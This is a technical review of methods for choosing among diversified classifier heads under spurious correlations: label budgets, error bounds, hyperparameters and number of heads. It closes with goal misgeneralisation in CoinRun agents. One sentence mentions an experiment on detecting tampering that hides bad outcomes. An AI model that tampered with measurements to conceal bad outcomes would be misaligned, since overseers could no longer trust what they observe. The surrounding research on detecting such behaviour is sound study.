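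Someone who picks the better head nine times in ten would lose 5 points on average when the heads are 50 points apart. Looking at more images would reduce this loss only if the person's mistakes varied from image to image.

MNIST-CIFAR is an easy case because the digit and the photograph occupy separate halves of the image. Waterbirds should also be fairly easy, since the bird and background are in different places. But in one of the CelebA-CC tasks, the label is an open mouth and the spurious feature is lipstick. A heatmap centred on the lips would fit either head, because it shows only where a feature is. Some features may not be visible to people. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of networks that predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that nobody has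 yet been able to see.

Lee and colleagues also suggest automating the comparison with existing outlines of objects, such as those in the ImageNet and COCO image collections, but did not test this. The outlines would have to mark the intended object, so the extra information would come from the people who drew them.

A written description can also rule out one of the two cases. For example, "The label names the bird, whatever is behind it" is true of only one head. Someone still has to turn the description into a test, such as pasting the same bird onto several backgrounds and keeping the head whose answer stays the same. This test needs no target labels in the usual sense, although the requirement that the answer stay the same serves as a label for each pasted picture.

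No one appears to have published a measurement of how well a written description selects among diversified heads. The closest evidence is the tampering experiment with ACE, where Daniels and colleagues used the knowledge that tampering only ever hides bad outcomes.

### When source accuracy is a guide

Ordinary models with higher accuracy on source data often have higher accuracy on target data too. This pattern, called "accuracy on the line", seems to justify choosing a model by its source accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether the pattern also holds within parts of the target data.

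For each task they trained between 710 and 4,200 models with different architectures, starting weights and hyperparameters, and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a given size on which source accuracy and target accuracy had the lowest correlation:

$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^n} \ \text{corr}\big(a_{\text{source}},\, a_{\text{target}}(s)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_k s_k = m.$$

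Here $s_k$ is 1 if example $k$ is in the subset, and $m$ is the subset's size. The two vectors $a$ contain one accuracy per model, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale. Each subset was found with one group of models, and the final correlation was measured with a separate group. For each task, the table lists the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3.

| Task | Target examples | Largest such subset | Share |
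|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images (Camelyon17), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour images (Camelyon17), hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Animals in camera traps (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

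On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all target examples and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. Models with higher source accuracy therefore tended to do worse on about three quarters of the images, and the positive overall correlation came from the remaining quarter. A user who chose by source accuracy would probably raise the average but worsen results for most patients.

Hard or mislabelled examples alone do not explain the negative correlation. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that the models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero. In random subsets, it stayed strongly positive. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear when they used different model architectures to find the subset and to test it.

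These subsets are close to a worst case, because the search used target labels to find the examples on which source accuracy is most misleading. A real target population may be very different from them. Some data sets, such as PACS, contain only a small subset of this kind. It is hard to tell in advance whether a new population is affected. Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe the subsets, but the descriptions were unreliable. For example, one suggestion for the everyday objects in VLCS was "x-ray or radiographic".

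Wrong source labels can also reverse the positive relationship between source and target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks learned to classify handwritten digits whose colour was spuriously related to the label. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the networks that did better on the source distribution did worse on the target. The positive relationship remained when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels exactly.

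All of this evidence comes from ordinary models whose source accuracies differ, so it applies only by analogy to choosing among diversified heads, which score almost the same on source data.

### Confidence, agreement and error bounds

Confidence on the target images can be measured without labels, but it estimates accuracy well only if predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time on those images. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that nobody can verify this without target labels. They found that earlier estimates were accurate on average but far too optimistic for a sizeable fraction of shifts. A head that relies on the background may classify a cow in a desert as a camel with very high confidence, because its training data contained no counterexamples.

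When there are only two heads, agreement does not help to choose between them, since each agrees with the other equally often. With more heads, the one that agrees most with the rest represents the majority. If five of eight heads follow the background, choosing by agreement will probably select one of those five.

Rosenfeld and Garg's own method gives an upper bound on a classifier's target error instead of an estimate. It uses the disagreement discrepancy between a classifier $h$ and another classifier $f$, which is how much more often they disagree on target data $T$ than on source data $S$:

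$$\text{disc}(h,f) = P_T(h \neq f) - P_S(h \neq f).$$

If $f$ is the true labelling $y^*$, this is the target error of $h$ minus its source error. The true labelling is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a classifier $f^*$, called a critic, to make the discrepancy as large as possible. They assume that the true labelling gives no larger a discrepancy than the critic does. Then

$$\text{err}_T(h) \;\le\; \text{err}_S(h) + \text{disc}(h, f^*),$$

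plus an allowance for the limited number of examples. They report that the assumption held in practically every test they ran, and that the bound was much tighter than earlier ones.

Diversified heads look like a bad case for this method. The critic has to agree with $h$ on source data and disagree with it on target data, and diversification has already trained a head that does so. In DivDis the other head is a last layer on the same shared features. A critic of the simple kind that Rosenfeld and Garg suggest, a linear layer on those features, could therefore reproduce it. With perfect animal and background heads and four equal groups of target photographs, the results would be:

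| Head | Upper bound on error | True error if labels mean the animal | True error if labels mean the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Background | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The bound is therefore 50 points above the right head's error and equal to the wrong head's error. No valid bound could be lower for either head, because each has a 50% error in one of the two cases. The two bounds are equal, so they give no reason to prefer either head. This follows from the definitions and the impossibility argument, not from an experiment on trained DivDis heads.

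The bound can distinguish between heads when one of them is a compromise between the others. In the toy problem on the plane, without the added noise, the source data also allow a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates equally. The diagonal head disagrees with each single-coordinate head on 25% of the target points, so its error bound is 25%, while theirs is 50%. Choosing the head with the lowest bound would guarantee 75% accuracy whichever coordinate determines the labels, but it would never select the head that is 100% accurate. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a very bad result might accept this trade-off.

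*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) stresses that in practice the bound also depends on how well training finds the critic. Gradient descent can't maximise the discrepancy directly, so researchers maximise a smoother substitute. The paper proves that the substitutes in use can fail to maximise the true discrepancy. If the critic misses a rival function, the bound is too low. A better substitute would correct this by raising the bound, which would make it more trustworthy for diversified heads but not tighter.

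Another kind of bound cannot rank heads that have equal source errors. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) restates an inequality in which the difference between source and target error is at most a discrepancy plus a joint error. The discrepancy is the largest one over all pairs of functions in the class, so it is the same for every head. The joint error is the lowest combined source and target error that any single function achieves, so it is also the same for every head, and calculating it requires target labels.

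### Three comparisons of the chosen candidate with the best one

Three studies from 2026 measured how far a usable selection procedure fell short of the best candidate. None used diversified heads, so their selection problems are only analogous to choosing among DivDis or D-BAT heads.

| Study | Candidates | Information used to choose | Shortfall from the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakai and colleagues | Image classifiers with different training settings | Labelled source images | 13% of the range for the best rule, 39% for a random choice |
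| Crosse and colleagues | Five predictors of student dropout | Labelled examples from the same courses | 0.9 to 1.9 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 instructions for a small language model | A larger model's answers to 80 questions | 1.1 points on average |

Nakai and colleagues compared rules for finding classifiers that lose little accuracy on corrupted images. The best rule measured how much the loss rises after a small change to the network's weights. The size of the gradient with respect to the input did almost as well, with a mean normalised regret of 0.135, and accuracy on clean validation images was fairly close at 0.178. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order of these three rules is uncertain, but all three did clearly better than a random choice.

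Selecting the smallest drop from training accuracy can favour a poor classifier, since a drop from 85% to 70% is smaller than one from 99% to 75%. The main analysis largely avoids this problem because it includes only networks with a source cross-entropy of at most 0.01. Each misclassified image adds at least $\ln 2$ to the total loss, so these networks misclassify at most about 1.4% of the source images. Among them, the network with the smallest drop nearly always has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, as long as both training measurements use the same procedure.

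These candidates therefore resemble diversified heads in their near-perfect fit to the source data. However, the rules work because they rely on knowledge about the shift. Blurring a picture of a dog does not change its label, so a classifier whose answers survive small changes is likely to be the better one. This knowledge does not help determine whether the animal or the background is the intended feature, and a background head may be just as stable as an animal head. Even with corrupted images, the rules were unreliable in some comparisons. When networks of one architecture differed only in learning rate, many of the rules ranked them no better than chance.

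Crosse and colleagues used two weeks of a student's activity in an online course to predict whether the student would be inactive for the next two. The per-example oracle scored 82.5% and the best single predictor 76.2%. Selectors trained to choose a predictor for each student scored between 74.3% and 75.3%. The researchers identified the best single predictor on the test set, so the selection gap for choosing one predictor for all students is measured from 76.2%, not 82.5%.

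In a larger version of the experiment, with 8,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, the best predictor in hindsight scored 75.3% and the one with the highest training accuracy scored 74.4%, a selection gap of 0.9 points. Across four training set sizes, the gap ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 points. It was small even though the per-example oracle scored much higher, probably because the five predictors were about equally good overall.

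The learned selectors lacked information about which predictor would be right. In 61% of comparisons between a student and one of the ten most similar students, the two had different best predictors. Ten times as much training data hardly changed this. Some of these differences are harmless, though, because at least two predictors were right for 78% of the students, and for those students it made little difference which one counted as best.

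### When more data does not help

Zhang and colleagues' method chooses among instructions by counting how often the small model's answers match those of a larger teacher model, which was 94% to 99% accurate on the test questions. With 80 reserved questions, the method chose the best instruction in 12 of 24 archives. In the other 12, the chosen instruction scored 0.8 to 3.3 points below the best one.

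Most of that loss seems to have come from the small sample or from differences between the reserved and test questions. When Zhang and colleagues counted matches with the teacher on the test questions themselves, they identified the most accurate instruction in 23 of the 24 archives. The average loss was 3.1 points with 20 reserved questions and 1.1 points with 80.

More questions help only if agreement with the teacher is a good substitute for accuracy. Zhang and colleagues separate the two problems in an upper limit on the expected loss of accuracy:

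$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \frac{Q + \omega}{\gamma}.$$

The term $Q$ covers the limits of the search and the sample, $\omega$ is the mismatch between agreement and accuracy, and $\gamma$ describes how closely a shortfall in one tracks a shortfall in the other. Choosing among $K$ instructions with $n$ questions contributes $\sqrt{\ln K/(2n)}$ to $Q$. For 12 instructions, this contribution falls from 12.5 points with 80 questions to 6.2 points with 320, while $\omega$ does not depend on $n$.

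Since this is an upper limit, it doesn't prove that a biased teacher always causes a loss, but a simple case shows how one can. Suppose the animal head is always right, the background head is right half of the time, and a teacher makes random mistakes on 20% of the images. The animal head then agrees with the teacher on 80% of the images and the background head on 50%, so the better head still wins. But if the teacher follows the background, it agrees with the background head on every image and with the animal head on only half, so the worse head wins, and a larger sample would make that wrong choice more certain.

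Teacher errors matter only where the candidates give different answers. Two instructions for the same model may lead to different answers on only a few questions, whereas diversified heads can disagree on half of the target data. With that much disagreement, a teacher with 95% accuracy on the target data is wrong on at most 10% of the examples where the heads disagree.

### Averaging the heads instead

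A user can also avoid the choice by adding up the heads' predicted probabilities. (A game-playing agent can likewise pursue the average of two reward hypotheses.) With two heads and two classes, the combined prediction changes nothing where the heads agree, and follows the more confident head where they disagree. If the more confident head is right on a share $c$ of the disagreements, the ensemble score and the mean-head score are related by

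$$E - M = d\,\big(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

Averaging therefore beats choosing a head at random only if the right head tends to be more confident. When a shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, the shortcut head may well be more confident, and averaging then does worse than a random choice.

Results for diversified models are mixed. Teney and colleagues' ensembles scored above the mean on BAR but slightly below it on PACS, while Rubinstein and colleagues' ensemble beat its best member on ImageNet-R. Two heads that rely on different features disagree systematically, so averaging them cancels fewer individual mistakes.

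In the noise-free toy problem, if one head uses the horizontal coordinate and the other uses the vertical one with equal strength, averaging their probabilities gives the diagonal boundary, which has 75% accuracy, the same as the mean-head score. Choosing a head at random has the same expected accuracy but gives the user either 100% or 50%, so averaging removes the risk of getting the bad head. It also removes any benefit of training two heads because, according to Lee and colleagues, the diagonal is the simplest boundary and the one that existing methods learn.

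## Hyperparameters, number of heads and unlabelled data as further choices

Before anyone selects a head, whether using 16 target labels or none, someone has to choose the unlabelled images, the network, the number of heads and the weights of the loss terms. Any of these choices can use target labels or group labels, which also record the shortcut (for example, the background behind each bird). A label budget that covers only the final choice of head omits any labels used for these earlier choices.

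Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested these choices on DivDis and D-BAT. They assume an oracle that picks the best head, because no selection procedure can make up for a hypothesis that is missing from the set. A low score in their experiments is therefore a failure of the set of heads, and picking a different head would not have helped. (For D-BAT, some of their tables always score the second model, which was occasionally a little worse than the first.)

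### The unlabelled data

DivDis and D-BAT both make heads differ on unlabelled data, so the content of that data affects which heads they find. Benoit and colleagues describe it by the spurious ratio, the share of examples on which a spurious hypothesis $h$ and the true labelling $h^*$ agree:

$$r_D^h = P_{x \sim D}\big[h^*(x) = h(x)\big].$$

A spurious ratio of 1 means a complete spurious correlation. At 0.5 the data are balanced, and at 0 they are inversely correlated, so the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. With two features, the spurious ratio is one minus the mix rate that ACE uses.

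Benoit and colleagues work out the effect exactly for the toy problem on the plane, where either coordinate predicts the source labels. They assume that the first head has learned the wrong coordinate and ask what the second head learns. To compare only the penalties, they use DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after another, as D-BAT does.

| Spurious ratio of unlabelled data | Second head of D-BAT | Second head of DivDis-Seq |
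|---|---|---|
| 0 | The intended rule | The diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | The first head with its labels flipped | The intended rule |

Each method succeeds on the data that suit its penalty. At a ratio of 0, DivDis-Seq finds the diagonal instead, because the diagonal agrees with the first head on half of the points. At 0.5, D-BAT's penalty still favours disagreement on every point. Only the first head with its predictions flipped disagrees that much, and it gets every source label wrong.

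Between these two cases, the DivDis-Seq boundary turns gradually towards the intended one. The formula for its angle implies that the second head's accuracy on balanced target data is

$$1 - \frac{1-2r}{4(1-r)},$$

which is 75% at a ratio of 0, 83% at 0.25 and 100% at 0.5.

The same pattern appeared with images. Benoit and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on images that each join a digit to a car or truck, and varied the ratio at which zeros appeared with cars in the unlabelled images. The test images were always balanced. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from these values. Accuracy fell to chance for both methods as the ratio approached 1, where the unlabelled images no longer separate the two features. Daniels and colleagues later found the same two best ratios in results averaged over six data sets.

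The losses were much smaller on photographs of faces. In a version of CelebA-CC with hair colour as the label and gender as the shortcut, D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a ratio of 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, while DivDis-Seq scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Each method did better at its own best ratio, but by less than 2 points, and DivDis-Seq matched D-BAT even at a ratio of 0, which favours D-BAT. Both dropped to about 74% at a ratio of 1. So although a mismatch can cause a 30-point loss on a constructed task, a loss that large is not typical.

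Calculating the spurious ratio requires the true labels of the unlabelled data, which the user does not have. Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two penalties according to an estimate of the ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio, but both need information about the target data. Rubinstein and colleagues avoid the separate unlabelled set by making models disagree on hard training images, but this cannot separate two rules under a complete spurious correlation, because any two heads that fit every training label agree on every training image.

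In several DivDis experiments, the unlabelled data were balanced from the start. Lee and colleagues used the original validation set of Waterbirds, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. For the chest X-rays, they sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a chest drain. This sampling requires labels for the shortcut itself, because someone has to record which patients have a drain.

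Anyone with those annotations can also choose a head without using any diagnoses, by checking which head's predictions correlate with the presence of a drain and keeping the other head. The 16 diagnoses that DivDis used for selection may therefore have been the less important part of the supervision.

An even split by drain also does not guarantee a spurious ratio of 0.5. Suppose every patient with a drain has a collapsed lung, and so does a share $q$ of the others. In a half-and-half sample, drain and disease then agree on

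$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

of the images. If $q$ is 20%, the ratio is 0.9, far from the value that suits DivDis. A mismatch of this kind may be one reason why DivDis gained only 0.02 in area under the curve on patients without a drain.

### The network and its pretraining

Benoit and colleagues trained both methods from ten starting points, two networks with random weights and eight pretrained on ImageNet. The networks were mostly ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Some of the eight were pretrained with ImageNet's labels (supervised) and others without labels, for example by learning to match two altered copies of the same image (MoCo-v2) or to fill in hidden patches (MAE). The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home.

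| Data | Method | Best network | Second-best network | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | DivDis | ResNet-50, supervised: 70.5 | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2: 49.4 | 21.1 |
| Waterbirds-CC | D-BAT | ResNet-50, supervised: 67.7 | ViT-B/16, supervised: 57.2 | 10.5 |
| Office-Home | DivDis | ViT-B/16, supervised: 70.7 | ResNet-50, supervised: 55.9 | 14.8 |
| Office-Home | D-BAT | ViT-B/16, supervised: 79.2 | ViT-B/16, MAE: 61.9 | 17.3 |

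The best network for one data set can be a poor choice for another. The supervised transformer was the best network for DivDis on Office-Home, but on Waterbirds-CC it scored 22.7%, slightly below a ResNet-50 with no pretraining. ImageNet accuracy is not a reliable way to choose a network either. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning but was well below the best network in all four comparisons.

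That leaves target labels as the obvious way to choose a network. Benoit and colleagues chose their best models by validation accuracy. For each network, they also tuned the weight of the diversity penalty and, for D-BAT, the length of training. A user who copied this procedure and then used 16 labels to choose between two heads would have used far more than 16 labels in total.

Small decisions affect the results even when the network is fixed. DivDis scored 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC in Lee and colleagues' experiments but 70.5% in Benoit and colleagues', although both used the best of two heads on a pretrained ResNet-50. To make the comparison with D-BAT fair, Benoit and colleagues used a different copy of the Waterbirds images and switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally trains with. Either change could explain some of the 12-point difference.

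Their results also include the score of the other model, which is missing from D-BAT's original table. With the supervised ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-CC, the first model had a worst-group accuracy of 30.1% and the second 67.7%. Choosing between them at random would give 48.9% on average, a selection gap of 18.8 points. With the supervised transformer on Office-Home, the two models scored 75.9% and 79.2%, so the gap was less than 2 points. On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered far more than diversification or selection. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the transformer raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 17.6 points, while D-BAT's second model added 3.3.

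### Network and unlabelled data together

Benoit and colleagues built a case in which the best network depends on the unlabelled data, so the two cannot be chosen separately. The true labelling divides the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They took two other labellings of the same images from earlier work, one that a multilayer perceptron (a simple network without convolutions) learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agree, so each network's first D-BAT model should learn the labelling that is easy for that network.

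They then made two unlabelled sets. In each, the true label always opposed one of the preferred labellings and agreed with the other labelling half the time.

| Labelling that the true label always opposes | Perceptron | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The perceptron's preferred one | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The ResNet's preferred one | 55.4 | 77.0 |

The second model finds the true labelling when that labelling is the opposite of whatever the first model learned on the unlabelled images. For the other network, the spurious ratio is 0.5, the value at which D-BAT fails in the toy problem. With identical training data, an experimenter would pick the perceptron after comparing the networks on one unlabelled set, but the ResNet after comparing them on the other.

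This construction is deliberately extreme and covers only D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to behave similarly but found it too hard to design a matching test. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a network chosen on one hospital's images when the unlabelled images come from another.

### More heads

Training more heads might be an easy way to make up for a badly chosen network or unlabelled set. Pagliardini and colleagues motivate D-BAT with a picture of models spread out to "cover the entire space of possible solutions", so that one lies near the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues tested this by raising the number of heads, $K$, from two to five in the second-best network from each comparison above. The first four rows of the table give the score of the best head.

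| Data | Method | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Waterbirds-CC | D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Office-Home | DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |
| Office-Home | D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Waterbirds-CC | D-BAT, newest head only | 57.1 | 45.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| Office-Home | D-BAT, newest head only | 61.9 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 61.7 |

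None of these scores is close to the best network's. The small rise for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 10 points with two heads and 6 with three).

D-BAT's best score cannot fall, because each new model joins a set that keeps the old ones. It stays at 57.1% on Waterbirds-CC because the third, fourth and fifth models are all worse than the second. The penalty itself suggests a reason. Take an image to which the first two models confidently give opposite labels, and let $q$ be the probability that a third model gives to one of the two classes. Its penalty on that image is

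$$-\log q - \log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.5$. Training therefore pushes the third model to be undecided on exactly the images that separate birds from backgrounds. Office-Home has 65 classes, so a third model can disagree with both earlier ones by choosing a third item, and there the third model was as good as the second.

DivDis trains all its heads afresh for each value of $K$, so its best score can fall as $K$ grows, and on Office-Home it did. The heads share almost all of the network, and the diversity penalty in these experiments is an average over pairs of heads. Two heads make one pair, five make ten and 64 make 2,016. Benoit and colleagues tried up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC and found that the best head got worse as the number grew. Their preliminary explanation is that averaging over so many pairs leaves the penalty poorly optimised beyond about eight heads. They suggest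 penalising the worst pair instead.

A third head may also be unnecessary on Waterbirds-CC, because two heads can cover its one intended feature and one obvious shortcut. The four-block collages have four features that predict the label, and more heads helped there. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of DivDis heads from two to four, the best score rose from 66.5% to 75.1% on house numbers, from 62.5% to 66.1% on clothing and from 51.5% to 53.4% on vehicles. Teney and colleagues' best scores on the collages also kept rising up to 96 models. Benoit and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against adding heads when the data contain one main shortcut, and weaker evidence when they contain several. Lee and colleagues call the correct number of heads crucial on the collages, but a user with new data does not know how many features predict the label.

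### A thousand different heads, all at chance

Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee an accurate hypothesis, however many heads there are. Their Proposition 2 states that, for a two-class task with $n$ target examples, there is a set of $2n-1$ hypotheses in which every pair agrees on at most half of the examples and no hypothesis has an accuracy above 50%.

Four images are enough to show how this works. Suppose the true label of each is 0, and seven heads label them as follows:

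0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111.

Any two of these rows agree on at most two images. Six of the heads are right on two images and the last is right on none. If the true labels are different, flipping the same columns in every row gives seven heads with the same properties. The general proof does this with a Hadamard code, a known list of $2n$ strings of length $n$ in which any two differ in at least half of their positions. One string becomes the true labelling, and the rest are the hypotheses. (Such codes do not exist for every $n$. With three images, for example, no set of five heads meets the conditions, so the proposition needs a suitable number of examples, such as a power of two.)

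The heads must also fit the source data, but a flexible enough network can label the source data correctly and still assign any labels to the target data. The proposition therefore rules out one argument for diversification, that enough heads which fit the source data and disagree on the target data must include a good one.

It proves only that such a set exists, not that training produces one. Gradient descent does not pick labellings at random. If it did, no feasible number of heads would be enough, because only about one random labelling in seven billion gets at least 600 of 1,000 two-class examples right.

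Benoit and colleagues examined the labellings that trained heads produce. They trained two new networks on a head's labels and measured how often the two agreed on new images. High agreement means the labels follow a pattern that networks learn easily. On Waterbirds, agreement was 0.55 for random target labels and 0.84 for the true ones. For heads from DivDis and D-BAT it was between 0.86 and 0.91, so these heads had learned regular patterns, unlike the scattered labellings in the proof.

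But those patterns were not always the intended one. With a ResNet-50 without pretraining, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 28.9% for DivDis and 25.3% for D-BAT. With ImageNet pretraining, it was 81.3% for DivDis and 59.1% for D-BAT. The agreement measure was high in all four cases. Whether the set contains a good head thus depends heavily on which patterns the network already learns easily.

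### Harder selection from a larger set

Extra heads that do not raise the best score can still make selection harder. On Waterbirds-CC, for example, D-BAT's first two models have worst-group accuracies of 33.1% and 57.1%, a difference of 24 points. The next three models score about 45%, which narrows the gap between the best and second-best models to less than 12 points.

The number of labels in Lee and colleagues' guarantee depends mainly on the gap between the best two heads. If average accuracies moved closer together in the same way, five models would need about five times as many random labels as two, and the benefit would still be 57.1%. A wrong pick would usually do less harm, because the added models are better than the first model. The mean score hardly changes, at 45.1% for two models and 45.0% for five.

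On Office-Home the five models score within 2 points of one another, so a random choice loses only about a point. Chance also inflates the best measured score more when there are more heads to choose from, so the oracle's 0.7-point gain from adding a third model is weak evidence that the third model helps.

### The loss weights

The DivDis objective has two weights, $\lambda_1$ for the mutual information between heads and $\lambda_2$ for the share of each predicted label. On ordinary Waterbirds, Lee and colleagues tried four values of each weight, for a total of 16 settings. They also compared DivDis with three older methods, tuning each method once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy. CVaR DRO trains on the examples with the highest loss. Learning from Failure (LfF) and Just Train Twice (JTT) give extra weight to examples that a first, biased network gets wrong. All scores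 in the table are worst-group accuracies.

| Data | Accuracy used for tuning | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds | Average | 81.0 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 62.0 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 55.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 64.4 |
| CelebA | Average | 55.0 | 40.6 | 24.4 | 36.1 |

The older methods lose between 14 and 53 points when the experimenter has no group labels for tuning. DivDis loses 4.6 points on Waterbirds and none on CelebA. However, its CelebA score is low, and with group labels for tuning, all three older methods beat it there, JTT by 26 points. DivDis is the best choice in this comparison for someone without group labels, but for someone who has them, it is close to the best only on Waterbirds.

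Tuning on average accuracy still uses labelled target data. Lee and colleagues reply that source accuracy alone is enough to tune DivDis. They measured source accuracy, average target accuracy and worst-group target accuracy for every setting on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the three rose and fell together.

But those were the ordinary versions of the two data sets, in which some source examples break the correlation. On Waterbirds, a head that follows the background gets those examples wrong, so source accuracy gives some information about which feature the heads use. Waterbirds-CC has no such examples. Ordinary training, which is DivDis with both weights at zero, also fits the source labels there, so source accuracy gives no reason to prefer the DivDis weights to zero, even though worst-group accuracy is 75 points lower with zero weights.

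In the toy problem with a spurious ratio of 0, the second DivDis-Seq head is the diagonal, which gets every source label right but a quarter of the balanced target points wrong, so source accuracy cannot be used to detect the error. Source accuracy is more useful for D-BAT, whose penalty conflicts with the source labels at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5 and makes the second model misclassify training points. It can therefore help detect a weight so large that it damages the fit to the training data, but it cannot show that the heads have found the right features.

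Daniels and colleagues argue that DivDis and D-BAT offer no principled criterion for choosing hyperparameters or deciding when to stop training. In their experiments, which used no target labels for tuning, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 67.7% on ordinary Waterbirds, 13 points below the score Lee and colleagues obtained by tuning on average target accuracy. The two teams' training set-ups differ, so tuning may explain only part of the gap. Salaudeen and colleagues found that source accuracy can be misleading on large parts of a target set, which is another reason for caution about tuning without target labels, although they compared separate models rather than settings of one method.

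Better tuning cannot always correct for the earlier choices either. On the images of digits with cars and trucks, Benoit and colleagues used labelled, balanced validation images to pick the best penalty weight for each spurious ratio. D-BAT still did best on inversely correlated data and DivDis on balanced data.

For the tasks with a complete spurious correlation, Lee and colleagues list a $\lambda_1$ of 10 for images and 1,000 for text, without stating which data they used to choose these values. If they used target labels, DivDis needed more of them on these tasks than the 16 used to choose a head. The second weight, $\lambda_2$, matters less. Setting it to zero lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC and raised it from 85.6% to 85.9% on the open-mouth task.

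## Choosing between reward hypotheses and policies in games

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes into actions. Its return is the total reward from one episode, which in a game is usually one attempt at a level. When training levels are ambiguous, several reward functions and several policies can fit them, so a hypothesis can be either a reward function or a policy.

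The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

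This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs well at that goal, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten seeds and found that the agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so the agents seem to have collected most of their coins by accident.

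In classifier terms, going right is a complete spurious correlation, and a few exceptions can break it. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agents' behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In Shah, Varma and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough. Both remedies require a correct reward on levels where the two goals differ. Users who lack such a reward can choose between hypotheses instead.

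### Two reward functions and one question

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe a way to choose the goal without any reward from the test levels:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right end and learns which situations bring a reward. Each situation consists of the last two game images and a grey bar whose shade encodes the action.
2. It explores 50 test levels, moving mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no reward information.
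3. An algorithm called ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded training situations. It produces two reward functions, $R_0$ for reaching the right end and $R_1$ for getting the coin.
4. A person looks at two images, one that scores highly under each function, and picks the one that shows success.
5. The agent trains for 100,000 more time steps on test levels, using the chosen function in place of the real reward.

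The exploration in step 2 serves the same purpose as the unlabelled target data in DivDis, and it covers at most 2,500 time steps. If none of the images from those steps had shown a coin away from the right end, ACE could not have used them to tell the two goals apart.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent without step 4. This agent, which they call "prudent", maximises the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

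| Agent | Levels where it got the coin (%) | Points above always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50 | |
| Standard agent | 59.13 | 3.63 |
| Agent using the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$ | 65.42 | 9.92 |
| Agent using the chosen function, $R_1$ | 71.70 | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, because 16.20 is more than four times 3.63. The difference between the two agents is 12.57 points. The always-right agent is also a poor baseline, since it doesn't try to avoid monsters. An agent that ignores the coin but survives longer will run into more coins by accident, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest this may explain the standard agent's extra 3.63 points. Testing the standard agent with an invisible coin would show whether it does.

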